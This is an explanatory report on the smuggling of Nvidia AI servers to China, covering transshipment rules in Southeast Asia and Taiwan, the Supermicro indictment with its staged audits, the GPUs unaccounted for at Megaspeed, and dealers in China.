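Singapore's basic position is unchanged. Its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, said that it follows internationally agreed export controls but has no legal duty to enforce another country's unilateral ones, which include the American chip controls (Malay Mail's *Nvidia chips for DeepSeek?* (2025)). But Singapore's customs service opened a parallel inquiry in 2025 into possible breaches of the country's own trade laws, which could cover false import or export declarations.

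Malaysia went further in July 2025, when its trade ministry began to require a permit and at least 30 days' notice to export, transship or send in transit high-performance US-origin AI chips. Under that rule, the conduct described in the email about Earthmade's 27 servers would also have been an offence in Malaysia. The permit requirement also gives Malaysian customs a reason to hold a shipment even if no one deceived the supplier.

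The rule works only if the exporter declares the chips or an officer finds them. In May 2025, two months before the rule began, a Shanghai company called Kezhan received an $11 million shipment from Malaysia that was labelled "storage chassis" in its papers. Kezhan has also disclosed 32 H200 servers at a data centre in Shanghai, according to IBTimes UK's *NVIDIA-Powered Servers Surface at Alice Huang-Linked China Site*. If the shipment consisted of those servers, they cost about $344,000 each, a plausible price. No published evidence shows that it did, and Kezhan could have bought ordinary storage equipment.

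Taiwan plans the largest change. Its courts cannot currently punish anyone for exporting AI chips to China without permission, so the Keelung prosecutors relied on breach of trust and forgery laws. The economy minister, Kung Ming-hsin, said in October 2026 that Taiwan would add AI servers and advanced chips to its controlled goods, and that shipping them to China would then be a crime (The Straits Times' *Taiwan to curb AI chip exports to China*). He gave no starting date. The change follows commitments Taiwan made in a trade deal with the United States.

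Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan targets illicit AI server exports to China with five-year prison terms* reports a planned penalty no longer than the sentence the Keelung prosecutors already want. The new law would mainly help by reducing what they have to prove. A reseller who forged nothing and worked alone would be hard to charge today, but under the new law the unauthorised shipment would be enough for a charge.

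Thailand appears to have done the least. It has no known permit rule like Malaysia's and no known prosecutions. American companies and officers, not Thai authorities, blocked the goods bound for Thailand in the Atlanta and Tampa cases. American investigators are examining whether a company involved in Thailand's national AI strategy helped divert Supermicro servers worth billions of dollars, according to Reporter.gr's *Σιγκαπούρη*.

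### Finding servers after they arrive

Measures that would help against false labels do little against transshipment. In the Los Angeles case, EconoTimes notes that the paperwork for shipments to Malaysia or Singapore looked valid when the goods left. If customs officers had opened every crate on the flight to Kuala Lumpur, they would have found correctly labelled H100 servers going to a country to which exports needed no licence.

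Somebody therefore has to check on the servers after they arrive. An American official can visit the named user, as one did in the ALX case, but only if the host government allows it, and the servers can still be shipped out a week later. The transit country's customs service is better placed to check because it records both their arrival and their departure.

Earthmade's 27 servers would have weighed about 3.5 tonnes at 130 kilograms each. A search of Malaysian records for shipments of about that weight that arrived from the United States and left for Hong Kong or mainland China within a month might well have found them, even if the second set of papers described them as something else. Their value would be another clue. If the "storage chassis" sent to Shanghai were empty cases at $3,000 each, $11 million would have bought more than 3,600 of them, enough to make a customs officer question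 the shipment.

Such a search would miss smugglers who split a load or wait a few months. It would also produce false alarms, because Malaysia and Singapore handle a lot of legitimate electronics. But few companies import eight-GPU servers, so customs could start by searching for those companies' names. The United States cannot run the search unless Malaysia shares its records.

In the Keelung case, Taiwanese customs officers stopped 56 servers worth about $56 million at Chinese prices, more than BIS seized in Houston. But they let 16 others go directly to China.

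Smugglers can also change routes faster than governments can change laws. The Keelung group used both Indonesia and Japan within a single order. The US licence requirement of November 2026 does not cover Taiwan or Japan, so a Taiwanese company falsely presented as the user, like Flying Tiger, would still not need a US licence to buy B300 servers. For that route, checks by Nvidia and Supermicro and Taiwan's promised law matter more than the new rule.

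## Company insiders and staged inspections

A server maker's checks on buyers can fail because some of the people who make them want the orders to go through. On 19 March 2026, a federal court in Manhattan unsealed an indictment that accuses a co-founder of Supermicro and two other men of defeating the company's own checks. Prosecutors value the orders at about $2.5 billion, roughly eight times Earthmade's alleged sales.

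### Liaw, Chang, Sun and Company-1

Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, 71, founded Supermicro in 1993 with Charles Liang, now its chief executive, and Liang's wife, Sara Liu. According to *Supermicro's cofounder was just arrested for allegedly smuggling $2.5 billion in GPUs* (Gerut, 2026), Liaw owned 2.6% of the company. He resigned all his posts in 2018 after an internal investigation, returned as an adviser in 2021 and rejoined the board in December 2023. When agents arrested him, he was also senior vice-president of business development.

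Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, 53, was general manager of the Taiwan office, though the company calls him a sales manager. Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, 44, was a contractor and broker whom prosecutors describe as a "fixer".

The buyer was a Southeast Asian company that prosecutors call Company-1. Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers in China, and allegedly told Company-1's executives what to order. Supermicro assembled many of the servers in the United States, shipped them to its Taiwanese facilities and delivered them to Company-1 elsewhere in the region. A logistics company then repacked them in unmarked boxes for shipment to China, according to *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending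 AI chips to China* reports that the buyer was Thai and that the servers went to Alibaba, which denies receiving them.

Company-1 was already Supermicro's 11th-largest customer in the 2024 fiscal year, with $99.7 million of purchases (Gerut, 2026, *Supermicro—accused of smuggling $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips and servers*). That year ended in June 2024, so about $2.4 billion of the orders must have come in the following 18 months. The Wire China calculated in *Inside Job* (2026) that one in every 20 dollars Supermicro earned in 2024 and 2025 came from Company-1.

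### Three weeks in spring 2025

Sales to Company-1 needed no US licence at first, but the Biden administration's near-worldwide licence rule, which the Trump administration later dropped, was due to apply from 13 May. "We need to speed these up before May 13!" Liaw texted an executive at Company-1. A few days later he promised to ship 512 B200s, enough for 64 servers, by February.

Prosecutors allege that at least $510 million of American-assembled servers went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. That is about $170 million a week, seven times Company-1's average weekly purchases over the two years, which is consistent with a rush to beat the deadline.

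Prosecutors have not said how many GPUs were involved, so the table gives rough estimates that assume eight GPUs per server. The lower server price is what the buyers in the Atlanta case agreed to pay for mostly H100-class machines, and the higher is roughly what a Blackwell server costs in the United States.

| Average price of a server | GPUs for $510 million | GPUs for $2.5 billion |
|---|---|---|
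| $227,000 | 18,000 | 88,000 |
| $500,000 | 8,000 | 40,000 |

Even the lowest figure for those three weeks is nearly four times the estimate for everything Hao Global got to China. The $2.5 billion column is less certain, because it covers all of Company-1's purchases and prosecutors have not shown that every server went on to China. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, an FBI official mentions only "hundreds of servers". The New York version of the statement uses "significant quantities", which is easier to reconcile with $510 million.

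### Holds, leases and a "friendly" auditor

Supermicro's compliance team became suspicious as Company-1's orders grew, put shipments on hold and began audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a reading of the indictment. The sales executives Liaw and Chang, one of whom sat on the board, allegedly took steps to get the holds lifted. If sales executives can get a hold lifted, it only delays the sale.

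The team also needed to know whether Company-1 had space for so many servers. Chang allegedly helped produce false leases for data-centre space. A call to the landlord named on each lease might have shown that they were false.

The first audit took place in late 2024. Chang allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor, a Supermicro employee, to conduct it, and agreed with Company-1's executives on how to manage the auditor's access. Supermicro's accounting firm, EY, had resigned in October because it could no longer rely on what management told it, and Supermicro was at risk of losing its Nasdaq listing. These problems may have left senior managers with little attention for one customer's warehouses, though there is no direct evidence of this.

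Rybicki, an outside expert, told Fortune (2026) that the compliance team had apparently not detected the scheme. This seems slightly unfair, because the team had held shipments and ordered a second, stricter audit. Its suspicions were sound, but it lacked the means to test them and the power to act on them.

### The count of August 2025

Prosecutors allege that Sun and Chang filled Company-1's warehouses with non-working replicas of Supermicro's servers for the second audit. The real servers had already gone to China. Sun planned for about 100 workers, forklift operators, meals and a 20-seat shuttle bus between the hotel and the warehouse. After the audit, he texted Liaw that it had gone smoothly and covered 2,107 units in three warehouses. Liaw replied, "That's spectacular!" and was placing new orders within days.

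The figure of 2,107 comes from Sun, and it isn't clear that anyone independent checked it. Scannell (2026) reports in *Co-founder of tech company charged with diverting $2.5 billion* that one of the compliance auditors was "off-site enjoying entertainment" at Company-1's expense while Sun supplied photographs and videos of the staged servers. If other auditors were present, prosecutors have not described what they did.

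Even an accurate count of 2,107 servers would have covered less than half of what Company-1 bought over the two years. At the two prices in the table, that many servers would have cost between $480 million and $1.05 billion. Some of the purchases came after August, and the audit may have covered only certain orders, which could explain some of the difference. Still, the staging would have been much harder if the auditor had started with a list of everything Supermicro had sold to Company-1 and asked to see all of it.

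It was also strange to find the servers in warehouses, because Company-1 had claimed to be buying them for its own use and had produced leases for data-centre space. Servers that cost $480 million and last five years lose about $8 million of value each month they sit in boxes. A real operator might have to wait a few weeks for power or cooling, but three warehouses of idle machines should have prompted a visit to the data centre.

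### The Commerce Department's visit

In December 2025 BIS sent an officer for a post-shipment verification, a visit to check that exported goods are at the location listed in the paperwork. Some of the August replicas were still available. Before the officer arrived, Sun and another broker allegedly unboxed them, used a hair dryer to loosen labels and serial-number stickers, stuck labels on the replicas and their boxes, and repacked the replicas in Supermicro packaging.

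Sun met the officer himself. He allegedly introduced himself as "Michael", said he worked for Company-1's law firm, and answered the officer's questions.

Surveillance cameras in the warehouse had filmed the preparations, and the Justice Department published stills with Sun and the other broker circled. The footage is strong evidence because an inspector can't tell from a correctly labelled box whether someone swapped the label the day before. Prosecutors have not disclosed who ran the cameras or when investigators obtained the recordings. It is also unknown whether the officer believed what Sun told him, or whether BIS already suspected Company-1 when it arranged the visit. Prosecutors filed the indictment three months later.

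Tom's Hardware reports that the stickers came from the real servers, but the Justice Department's account does not include that claim. Since the replicas had already been used in the August audit, Sun and the broker may have been changing the replicas' numbers to match a different list of purchases.

In the ALX case, an American officer went to the customer's Singapore address and could not find the customer. Company-1, by contrast, had a real warehouse with thousands of boxes and people ready to answer questions. Site visits can expose careless smugglers, but they may reassure officials when a smuggler has prepared for them.

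### Sun's guilty plea and Liaw's defence

Sun pleaded guilty in Manhattan on 8 October 2026, and a court filing made the plea public the next day, according to *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (The Indian Express). Constantin (2026) also reported the plea in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*. Sun admitted four counts: conspiring to violate export controls, to smuggle goods, to defraud the United States and to obstruct justice. The March indictment did not include the obstruction count.

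Sun entered the plea under an agreement with prosecutors, and the court is due to sentence him on 8 September 2027. It is not public whether he agreed to testify. His sentencing date is six months after Liaw's trial is due to begin, which would be consistent with his being a cooperating witness.

Liaw pleaded not guilty on 1 April 2026 (Bloomberg, *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case*, 2026) and is free on a $5 million bond. His trial was due to start in November. The court moved it to March 2027 after his lawyer disclosed that Supermicro had received a grand jury subpoena, which could produce documents useful to the defence (Rubenfeld, *Supermicro co-founder’s US trial delayed after company receives subpoena*, 2026). Chang is still at large. Each of the three faced up to 20 years in prison on the most serious charge.

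Sun's plea makes it hard to dispute that somebody staged the inspections, but whether Liaw knew is a separate question. An honest salesman could have written several of his published messages. Such a salesman might hurry to ship a large order before a new licence rule, and might naturally reply "That's spectacular!" to news that a customer had passed an audit.

Other messages are harder to explain. In March 2025 the Company-1 executive sent Liaw an article about people accused of smuggling Nvidia chips to China and added, "I'm very concerned Wally." Liaw tried to reassure him and kept asking about GPU orders. In August a broker sent Liaw a Justice Department announcement of more arrests, and he replied with several sobbing-face emojis. A jury could take the emojis as fear of being caught or as a joke about a difficult market. Testimony from Sun, who reported to Liaw at the time, could settle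 which he meant.

### Supermicro's position and its internal review

Prosecutors have not charged Supermicro. The company pointed this out on the day of the arrests in *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026), and described the alleged conduct as a breach of its policies. It put Liaw and Chang on leave and ended its contract with Sun. Liaw left the board the next day. Liang later wrote to stakeholders that the three men had deceived the company too.

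The shipment holds and the second audit support the part of Liang's account that concerns the compliance team. But in 2006 the company pleaded guilty to illegally exporting computer equipment to Iran through a distributor in Dubai, and paid about $455,000 in fines and settlements to three government departments. It set up an in-house export control programme in response. The sentencing memo called the fines sufficient to deter other companies.

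On 7 April 2026 two independent directors, Scott Angel and Tally Liu, began a review of the alleged scheme and of Supermicro's trade compliance. They hired the law firm Munger, Tolles & Olson and the consultancy AlixPartners. Fortune (2026) reports that on 20 August the company announced it had disciplined staff in sales, technical support and business development for breaking its policies or code of conduct, and had dismissed some of them. Misconduct at the company therefore went beyond the three men in the indictment, though a breach of company policy need not mean smuggling. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American stock markets, has also subpoenaed documents about Supermicro's customers, including Company-1.

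The company appointed DeAnna Luna, its vice-president for global trade and sanctions compliance since 2024, as acting chief compliance officer. It also advertised several import and export compliance jobs, according to The National Law Review. Nobody has accused Luna of wrongdoing, and she knows the programme well. But she worked in the department that the accused allegedly got around, which is another reason for outsiders to judge the department's performance.

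Separately, Singapore's home affairs ministry said on 13 November that Supermicro had cooperated only to a limited extent with an inquiry there. The company replied that it had been responsive, according to Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer*.

Shareholders are also suing Supermicro, and their complaint quotes a former employee who said it was "widely known" that the company's chief growth officer had to leave because of emails to Nvidia. She had allegedly asked Nvidia to release chips with serial numbers linked to the diverted GPUs. Supermicro says she left voluntarily and did not manage its relationship with Nvidia, according to Tom's Hardware's *Supermicro sued by shareholders*. An unnamed person's account of office talk is weak evidence, but the claim is easy to test by checking whether the emails exist.

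### The Nvidia manager charged in Taiwan

In July 2026, reports including *Nvidia employee implicated in escalating Supermicro smuggling scandal* (Martindale, 2026) said an Nvidia employee was implicated in smuggling Supermicro servers. On 24 August, Keelung prosecutors indicted a manager at Nvidia's Taiwan office, accusing him of reporting a sham site inspection as complete. It is the first known indictment of an Nvidia worker over alleged illegal exports. The prosecutors call him the "central figure" in the scheme, according to China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026), which spells his surname Zhang. Other outlets spell it Chang, but he is not the Supermicro manager wanted in New York.

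The New York and Keelung prosecutions both involve Supermicro's Taiwan office, but they concern different buyers and GPU models, and the New York indictment charges nobody from Nvidia. Focus Taiwan reports that in the Keelung case, a Supermicro employee surnamed Wang allegedly knew that a sale was illegal and agreed to share the proceeds. Three of the nine accused also face embezzlement charges, according to The Korea Times' *Nvidia worker among 9 charged in Taiwan chip smuggling case* (2026).

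The buyer ordered two servers, then 64, then another 64. The first order was too small to trigger a site inspection and may have been a trial run. By the time the larger orders required an inspection, the buyer was an existing customer, and the man who allegedly arranged the inspection was involved in the plan.

After Liaw's arrest in March, an Nvidia spokesperson called the enforcement mechanisms against diversion "rigorous and effective". If the Keelung allegations are true, one of Nvidia's own inspections was a fraud. The charges are untested, and all nine defendants are either contesting them or have yet to answer them. Prosecutors have not alleged that Nvidia's management knew of the plan. The case still weakens the argument for letting the chip supplier check on the server maker.

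### Inspections that would be harder to stage

The Next Web's *The dummy server and the chip war* argues that the controls rest almost entirely on what buyers declare and on the compliance of each company in the chain. That is mostly right, but in the Company-1 case inspectors did visit, twice for Supermicro and once for the US government. They looked at boxes, labels and numbers, all of which someone could prepare in advance.

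A working server is much harder to fake. Software running on a server can read the serial numbers of its data-centre GPUs, so an inspector can switch on a machine and compare the numbers with the seller's records. The inspector can test a random sample instead of every machine. If half of the 2,107 units had been replicas, a random sample of ten would have had a more than 99.9% chance of including at least one. If only a tenth had been replicas, a sample of 30 would have had a 96% chance. The inspector has to choose the sample, because a host would pick working machines.

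Inspectors usually can't switch on a server in a warehouse, because the building lacks the power and cooling. They could open a few boxes and look for the GPUs, but they should count boxed servers as unverified until they have seen them running in a data centre. This would inconvenience honest buyers whose data centres aren't finished. A seller could reasonably allow those buyers some time and hold back further orders in the meantime.

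Inspectors also have to be independent of the sale. In the alleged Company-1 scheme, Supermicro's Taiwan manager helped to choose one auditor, the customer entertained another, and a broker who profited from the orders supplied the pictures. In Keelung, the inspector was allegedly a conspirator. The seller could instead pay for an outside firm chosen by BIS or another body with no interest in the sale. A $100,000 inspection would have added 0.02% to the cost of the $510 million of servers that allegedly went to China that spring. The firm would still need to send different people each time and bar them from accepting hospitality, since customers could entertain them too.

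Sales staff gain from weak checks, so a company can delay commission on a large foreign order until an inspector has seen the servers running. That would give salespeople a reason to want the inspection done properly. It would have less effect on someone like Liaw, whose shares could rise with the company's revenue whatever his commission. Who can lift a hold on a shipment therefore matters more than how staff are paid, because a compliance officer who wants to stop a shipment is likely to lose to a board member who wants it to go.

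BIS could require server makers to report every hold on a large order of controlled GPUs, who lifted it, and why. Such a report on Company-1 would have shown officials a fast-growing customer whose orders worried the seller's own staff. BIS might then have visited before the rush in April instead of in December 2025, though an earlier visit would have achieved little if the officer had still seen only boxes.

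## Data centre operators whose chips cannot be accounted for

Company-1's inspectors saw boxes in warehouses, but a cloud company, which rents out computing power, can show inspectors a working data centre. It buys GPUs openly in its own name, installs some of them and has real customers. If it sent the rest to China, the machines still running would make it look honest. No court has found that a cloud company did this. Suspicion centres on Megaspeed, a Singapore company that imported far more GPUs than Nvidia listed at its sites.

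### Megaspeed's imports and Nvidia's count

Alice Huang founded Megaspeed in 2023. Nvidia approved it as a partner within four days, and Megaspeed became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*. Megaspeed's original parent was 7Road, a Chinese gaming company.

In December 2025, Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, worth at least $4.6 billion, since its founding, according to Malaysian and Indonesian customs records. Nvidia had catalogued servers and racks at Megaspeed's sites equivalent to about 86,000 GPUs, according to Bloomberg as quoted by Epoch AI. That leaves about 50,000 GPUs, or 37% of the imports, unaccounted for. At the average import price of about $34,000, they would have cost $1.7 billion, more than five times Earthmade's alleged sales.

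More than half of the imported hardware was Blackwell, but Nvidia's staff saw only a few thousand Blackwell GPUs when they visited the data centres. *Megaspeed's Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns*, a summary of Bloomberg's investigation, adds that Nvidia also inspected separate warehouses. A company official said the stored hardware had not gone to China but would not say whether there was enough of it to account for the difference.

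### Storage, transit and uncounted sites

The most plausible innocent explanation is that the chips are in storage. Megaspeed made most of its purchases in the six weeks before 15 May 2025, when the Biden administration's licence rule was due to apply. An honest operator had good reason to hurry and could have ended up with more servers than it had room for. If Blackwell servers draw about 14 kilowatts each, 50,000 GPUs would need nearly 90 megawatts before cooling, and that much power takes time to arrange. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told senators that computers often stay in boxes for weeks or months before a data centre sets them up.

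But most of the Blackwells had arrived more than six months before Bloomberg's report. If the hardware lasts five years, $1.7 billion of it loses about $28 million in value each month it sits in storage. A company with paying customers would want to use the hardware, so this explanation gets weaker the longer the gap lasts.

Some GPUs may have been in transit when Nvidia's staff made their count, because the customs records include a batch of Blackwells that arrived about a month before the report. This could explain only the latest arrivals. Others may have been at sites Nvidia had not visited, since Nvidia's description of Megaspeed's data centres to US officials differed from Megaspeed's public account.

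The subtraction could also be wrong. A server that went to Malaysia first and Indonesia later might appear twice in the customs records, and imports into other countries would not appear. Epoch AI therefore says that anywhere from none to all of the 50,000 may have reached China.

Megaspeed says its business is lawful and complies with US export controls. According to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*, it said on 12 November 2026 that it had hired an American law firm to count its GPUs, but it did not say how many it owned. A count by a firm that Megaspeed pays would persuade few of its critics. If it published each GPU's serial number and location, Nvidia and BIS could check the list.

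### Chinese customers who rent GPUs abroad

Megaspeed leases Nvidia capacity at many of its Southeast Asian sites to the Chinese technology company Alibaba. A Chinese customer can send its data to a GPU in Malaysia and get the results back, all over the internet, or carry the data there on hard drives, as the engineers in The Wall Street Journal's report did. The GPU stays in Malaysia, so an inspector would find it at the location listed in the export papers.

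Unlike smuggling, renting a Blackwell GPU abroad to a Chinese company was generally legal under US law until the remote-access rule of November 2026, with some restrictions on users and uses. A rental is also easier to undo, because the operator can cut off a remote customer, while nobody outside China can switch off a smuggled server.

Internal Megaspeed documents reviewed by Reuters describe contracts for $13.3 billion of Nvidia hardware in 2024 and 2025. Head Topics' *Megaspeed Recorded 13.3 Billion Dollars in Nvidia AI Hardware Contracts* reports that the documents do not show any of the hardware reaching China, or who used the computing power. Two of the largest entries, a $2.12 billion deposit for 615 systems and a $1.52 billion order for 440 Blackwell systems, involve Apex Enterprise Solutions, an Alibaba subsidiary in Singapore that is a different company from Apex Logistics.

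Both entries work out to roughly $3.45 million a system, which suggests 72-GPU racks. If so, they cover up to 76,000 GPUs, although some systems may appear in both. Alibaba's demand could explain why a young company bought so many Blackwells. There was also less need to smuggle the chips, since Alibaba could already use them legally in Malaysia. But Nvidia's staff saw only a few thousand Blackwells running. Alibaba's records of the computing power it received would help show whether the rest were in use.

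American investigators are also asking whether Megaspeed is really a Chinese company. If its ultimate parent were in China, its purchases would have needed a US licence from late 2023, even if every GPU had stayed in Malaysia. Nvidia said in 2025 that Megaspeed had no Chinese shareholders. C4ADS uses the company as an example of opaque ownership.

### The boxes and the investigations

Commerce Department officials began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 after their own monitoring found suspicious activity. In May 2025 they asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to the company. In June BIS agents and Singaporean police visited Megaspeed and interviewed Alice Huang, then its chief executive. The Justice Department later took the lead in a criminal investigation. The Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) takes this timeline from a statement the two departments issued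 on 16 November 2026. The statement announced no charges, and none are known as of early December.

Nvidia put Megaspeed on its internal "no sell" list in June 2025, a decision made by its general counsel, Tim Teter. Jensen Huang told senators that Nvidia had been inspecting shipments to Megaspeed and "got the impression they didn't want us to look at all the boxes", according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*. The government's request for records a month earlier may also have influenced Teter.

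The refusal is the strongest publicly known reason to doubt the innocent explanations, because a company can easily show its supplier boxes in storage. But it doesn't prove smuggling. Megaspeed may have wanted to protect its customers' confidentiality, or feared that inspectors would find some other breach of its agreements.

The batch of Blackwells that arrived in late 2025 came about five months after Megaspeed was put on the list. Server makers may have been filling old orders, or may not have regarded Nvidia's decision as binding on them. Either way, a chip supplier that wants to cut off a customer also has to stop its partners from selling to it.

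Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said the authorities had questioned Alice Huang and released her because there was no basis for prosecution, but were still examining whether Megaspeed broke Singaporean law (The News International's *Singapore doubles down on Megaspeed investigation*). Malaysia's trade ministry has been investigating for months whether Megaspeed's subsidiary Speedmatrix sent any servers abroad, but has not reached a conclusion. Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, said there was no evidence that the hardware had left the country.

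On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six companies linked to it, including Alibaba's Apex, to its Entity List, so they need a licence to receive US exports. Alibaba called Apex's listing "erroneous" and said Apex had never diverted restricted chips, according to *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026).

Officials put Megaspeed on the Entity List about two years after the investigation began. The company made most of its purchases during the investigation, when shipments to Malaysia did not need a licence, so officials could not block them by refusing one. They could have listed the company sooner, though that might have alerted it to the criminal inquiry. The listing makes new purchases harder but does not help locate the 50,000 GPUs.

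### Nvidia's statements from 2025 to December 2026

Nvidia changed its treatment of Megaspeed long before it changed its public position. The table is based on the Bloomberg summary, PC Gamer's *Financial Times report suggests chip smugglers shifted an alleged $1 billion worth* and International Business Times UK's *'I Counted Every One of Those Chips'*.

| Date | Public statement |
|---|---|
| May 2025 | Huang says he has seen no evidence of diversion |
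| July 2025 | Nvidia says there is "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" |
| November 2025 | Nvidia says Megaspeed's GPUs are "where they are supposed to be" |
| December 2025 | Nvidia says it has identified "substantially" all products sent to Megaspeed |
| 29 October 2026 | Huang says Nvidia "counted every one" of Megaspeed's chips |
| 3 December 2026 | Huang accepts that computers with Nvidia chips are being smuggled |

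Huang made the last statement under oath to the Senate Banking Committee. "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," he said, according to *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026). He did not accept that Megaspeed had smuggled any, saying Nvidia had found no proof against the company and was still investigating. He also denied that his earlier statements were lies.

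Nvidia's decision in June 2025 to stop selling to the customer is consistent with having found no proof of smuggling, since a supplier can reasonably stop selling to a customer it can't check. The decision is harder to reconcile with the November 2025 claim that the GPUs were where they should be, because the customer had denied Nvidia access to some boxes. Later visits may have let Nvidia check those boxes before Huang said that it had counted every chip, but Nvidia has not published the count. When Senator Elizabeth Warren asked Huang whether that statement was true, he said only that he had "made statements that were truthful".

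Huang also admitted to an affair with Alice Huang, who is not related to him. WKYU's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that he had not told Nvidia's board or the government about it, and that he continued it after learning that Nvidia had stopped selling to her company. He denied giving her confidential information. CBS News' *Nvidia lawyer contradicted Jensen Huang in interview, GOP chairman says* reports that Teter told lawmakers he had not known of the affair. Nvidia's decision to stop selling suggests that the relationship did not fully protect Megaspeed, but the people checking this customer could not take the chief executive's conflict of interest into account.

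It is also unclear who was supervising those checks. According to Representative Gregory Meeks, Huang told lawmakers in a closed interview that Teter was in charge of export compliance, but Teter told them in his own that he was not (Cyprus Mail's *US lawmakers question Nvidia's export control oversight after lawyer interview* (2026)). In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang described a global team that evaluates sales and looks for warning signs, and said that "no company alone can stop smuggling".

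The Justice Department has sent Nvidia subpoenas in its smuggling investigations, according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026). KIOS's source said that Nvidia was cooperating and that investigators did not regard the company as a target.

### Blackwell hardware in Shanghai

The best later evidence comes from Chinese loan documents. In November 2026 Bloomberg reported that Shanghai Shuoyao had used a GB300 NVL72, a rack of 72 Blackwell GPUs, as collateral for a loan of 96 million yuan (about $14 million). The rack was at the Yangtze River Delta Project, a Shanghai data centre with several investors linked to Alice Huang. Bloomberg looked up its serial number in a public warranty database and found that the Taiwanese company Gigabyte had made it.

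In a 2024 presentation to investors, Megaspeed also used an artist's impression of the project to illustrate its largest data centre, which it said was in a "specific area" of an unnamed country. Shuoyao says it is one of Megaspeed's service providers and describes their relationship as ordinary business. Bloomberg has no evidence that Megaspeed diverted hardware to the site.

The rack probably wasn't part of Megaspeed's buying rush in spring 2025, because server makers delivered the first GB300 racks that summer. The rack and the 32 H200 servers that Shanghai Kezhan disclosed at the same site contain about 330 GPUs, less than 1% of the gap. Kezhan also described a Blackwell server there, and another company listed older Nvidia servers. The documents cover only hardware the companies had offered as collateral.

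The $11 million shipment from Malaysia to Kezhan now looks more suspicious. Its papers listed the goods as "storage chassis" but gave the customs code for computing servers and a price of $264,108 per unit. At that price, the shipment held about 42 units. That number does not match the 32 H200 servers, but the goods were almost certainly servers of some kind.

Gigabyte refused to tell Bloomberg who first bought the GB300 rack. BIS could demand the buyer's name and then ask each later owner where the rack went. That would be a more direct test of whether the site's hardware came from Megaspeed than another comparison of totals.

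### Data centres taken apart after inspection

Megaspeed allegedly kept some boxes from inspectors. A report in December 2025 alleged that smugglers had installed Blackwell GPUs in data centres outside China, waited for inspectors to approve them, then dismantled the equipment and sent it to DeepSeek. Nvidia called the idea "far-fetched" but said it would investigate any credible tip, according to Alleyne (2025), who describes the report as unverified in *Nvidia Denies 'Far-Fetched' Claims as Chip-Smuggling Allegations Target China's DeepSeek*.

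There is no known later evidence that DeepSeek got chips this way. The Shanghai documents show that Blackwells reached a Chinese data centre, but not that the machines had run somewhere else first. The alleged frauds at Company-1 and in Keelung show that smugglers were willing to deceive inspectors, but both used cheaper methods. If replicas or a cooperative inspector are enough, smugglers have little reason to build a real data centre.

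But the cost alone would not rule it out. A hundred B300 servers need about 1.4 megawatts, so space for them would cost $280,000 a month at an illustrative rent of $200 a kilowatt. Selling those servers in China could bring in about $45 million more than they cost in the United States. Nvidia's scepticism is more convincing when it concerns the number of people who would have to keep quiet.

Whether or not the DeepSeek allegation is true, inspections have the weakness it describes. Even serial numbers read from running servers show only that the GPUs are there that day. A year later, the operator might have sold them legally to another company, moved them to a new site or sent them to China.

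Repeated visits would narrow that gap. If an operator had removed 5% of its servers, an inspector who asked to see 30 at random would have a 79% chance of finding at least one missing. Four such visits over a year would raise the chance to 99.8%. The operator would have to report sales, repairs and moves as they happened, or legitimate changes would look like smuggling. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software is meant to help between visits.

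Discovering that a server is missing doesn't bring it back, so a seller can also hold back the second half of a large order until inspectors have seen the first half running on two visits a few months apart. Megaspeed's six-week rush left no time for such visits. Waiting would do little harm to an operator that plans to stay in business, but one that plans to resell the servers would have to keep the first half running without knowing when the inspectors would return.

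## Dealers in China and the number of chips that reach them

Restricted chips that reach China usually pass through a dealer before anyone uses them. Chinese law does not forbid dealers to sell them, so dealers advertise, quote prices and talk to reporters, while the people who get the chips out of other countries try to avoid detection. Researchers estimate the size of the trade by adding up known diversions abroad and by counting sellers in China.

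### Shops, online listings and complete servers

In June 2023, two vendors in Huaqiangbei, an electronics district of Shenzhen, offered small numbers of A100s at $20,000 each, twice the usual price, according to The Japan Times (2023). They did not advertise the chips, but buyers could get them by asking discreetly. Allen said in his *Written Testimony* to the House science committee that there was no public evidence of large-scale smuggling before October 2023, but that industry sources told him of large H100 operations by early 2024.

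In mid-2024 The Wall Street Journal counted more than 70 distributors openly advertising what they said were Nvidia chips. Buyers could usually get the chips within weeks, and some distributors sold whole eight-GPU servers for around $300,000 (Semafor, *China’s underground AI chip market*, 2024). A month later The New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to sell the chips, and its reporter spoke to 11 of them. Several traders said customers often ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time. One trader provided evidence of a $103 million shipment of more than 2,000 chips from Hong Kong to the mainland (The Decoder, *Banned Nvidia AI chips worth over $100 million shipped to China*).

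The news site The Information interviewed people in eight networks that summer, and each network showed evidence of H100 deals worth more than $100 million, according to Allen. At about $50,000 a chip, the price in the $103 million shipment, the eight networks would have sold at least 16,000 chips in total.

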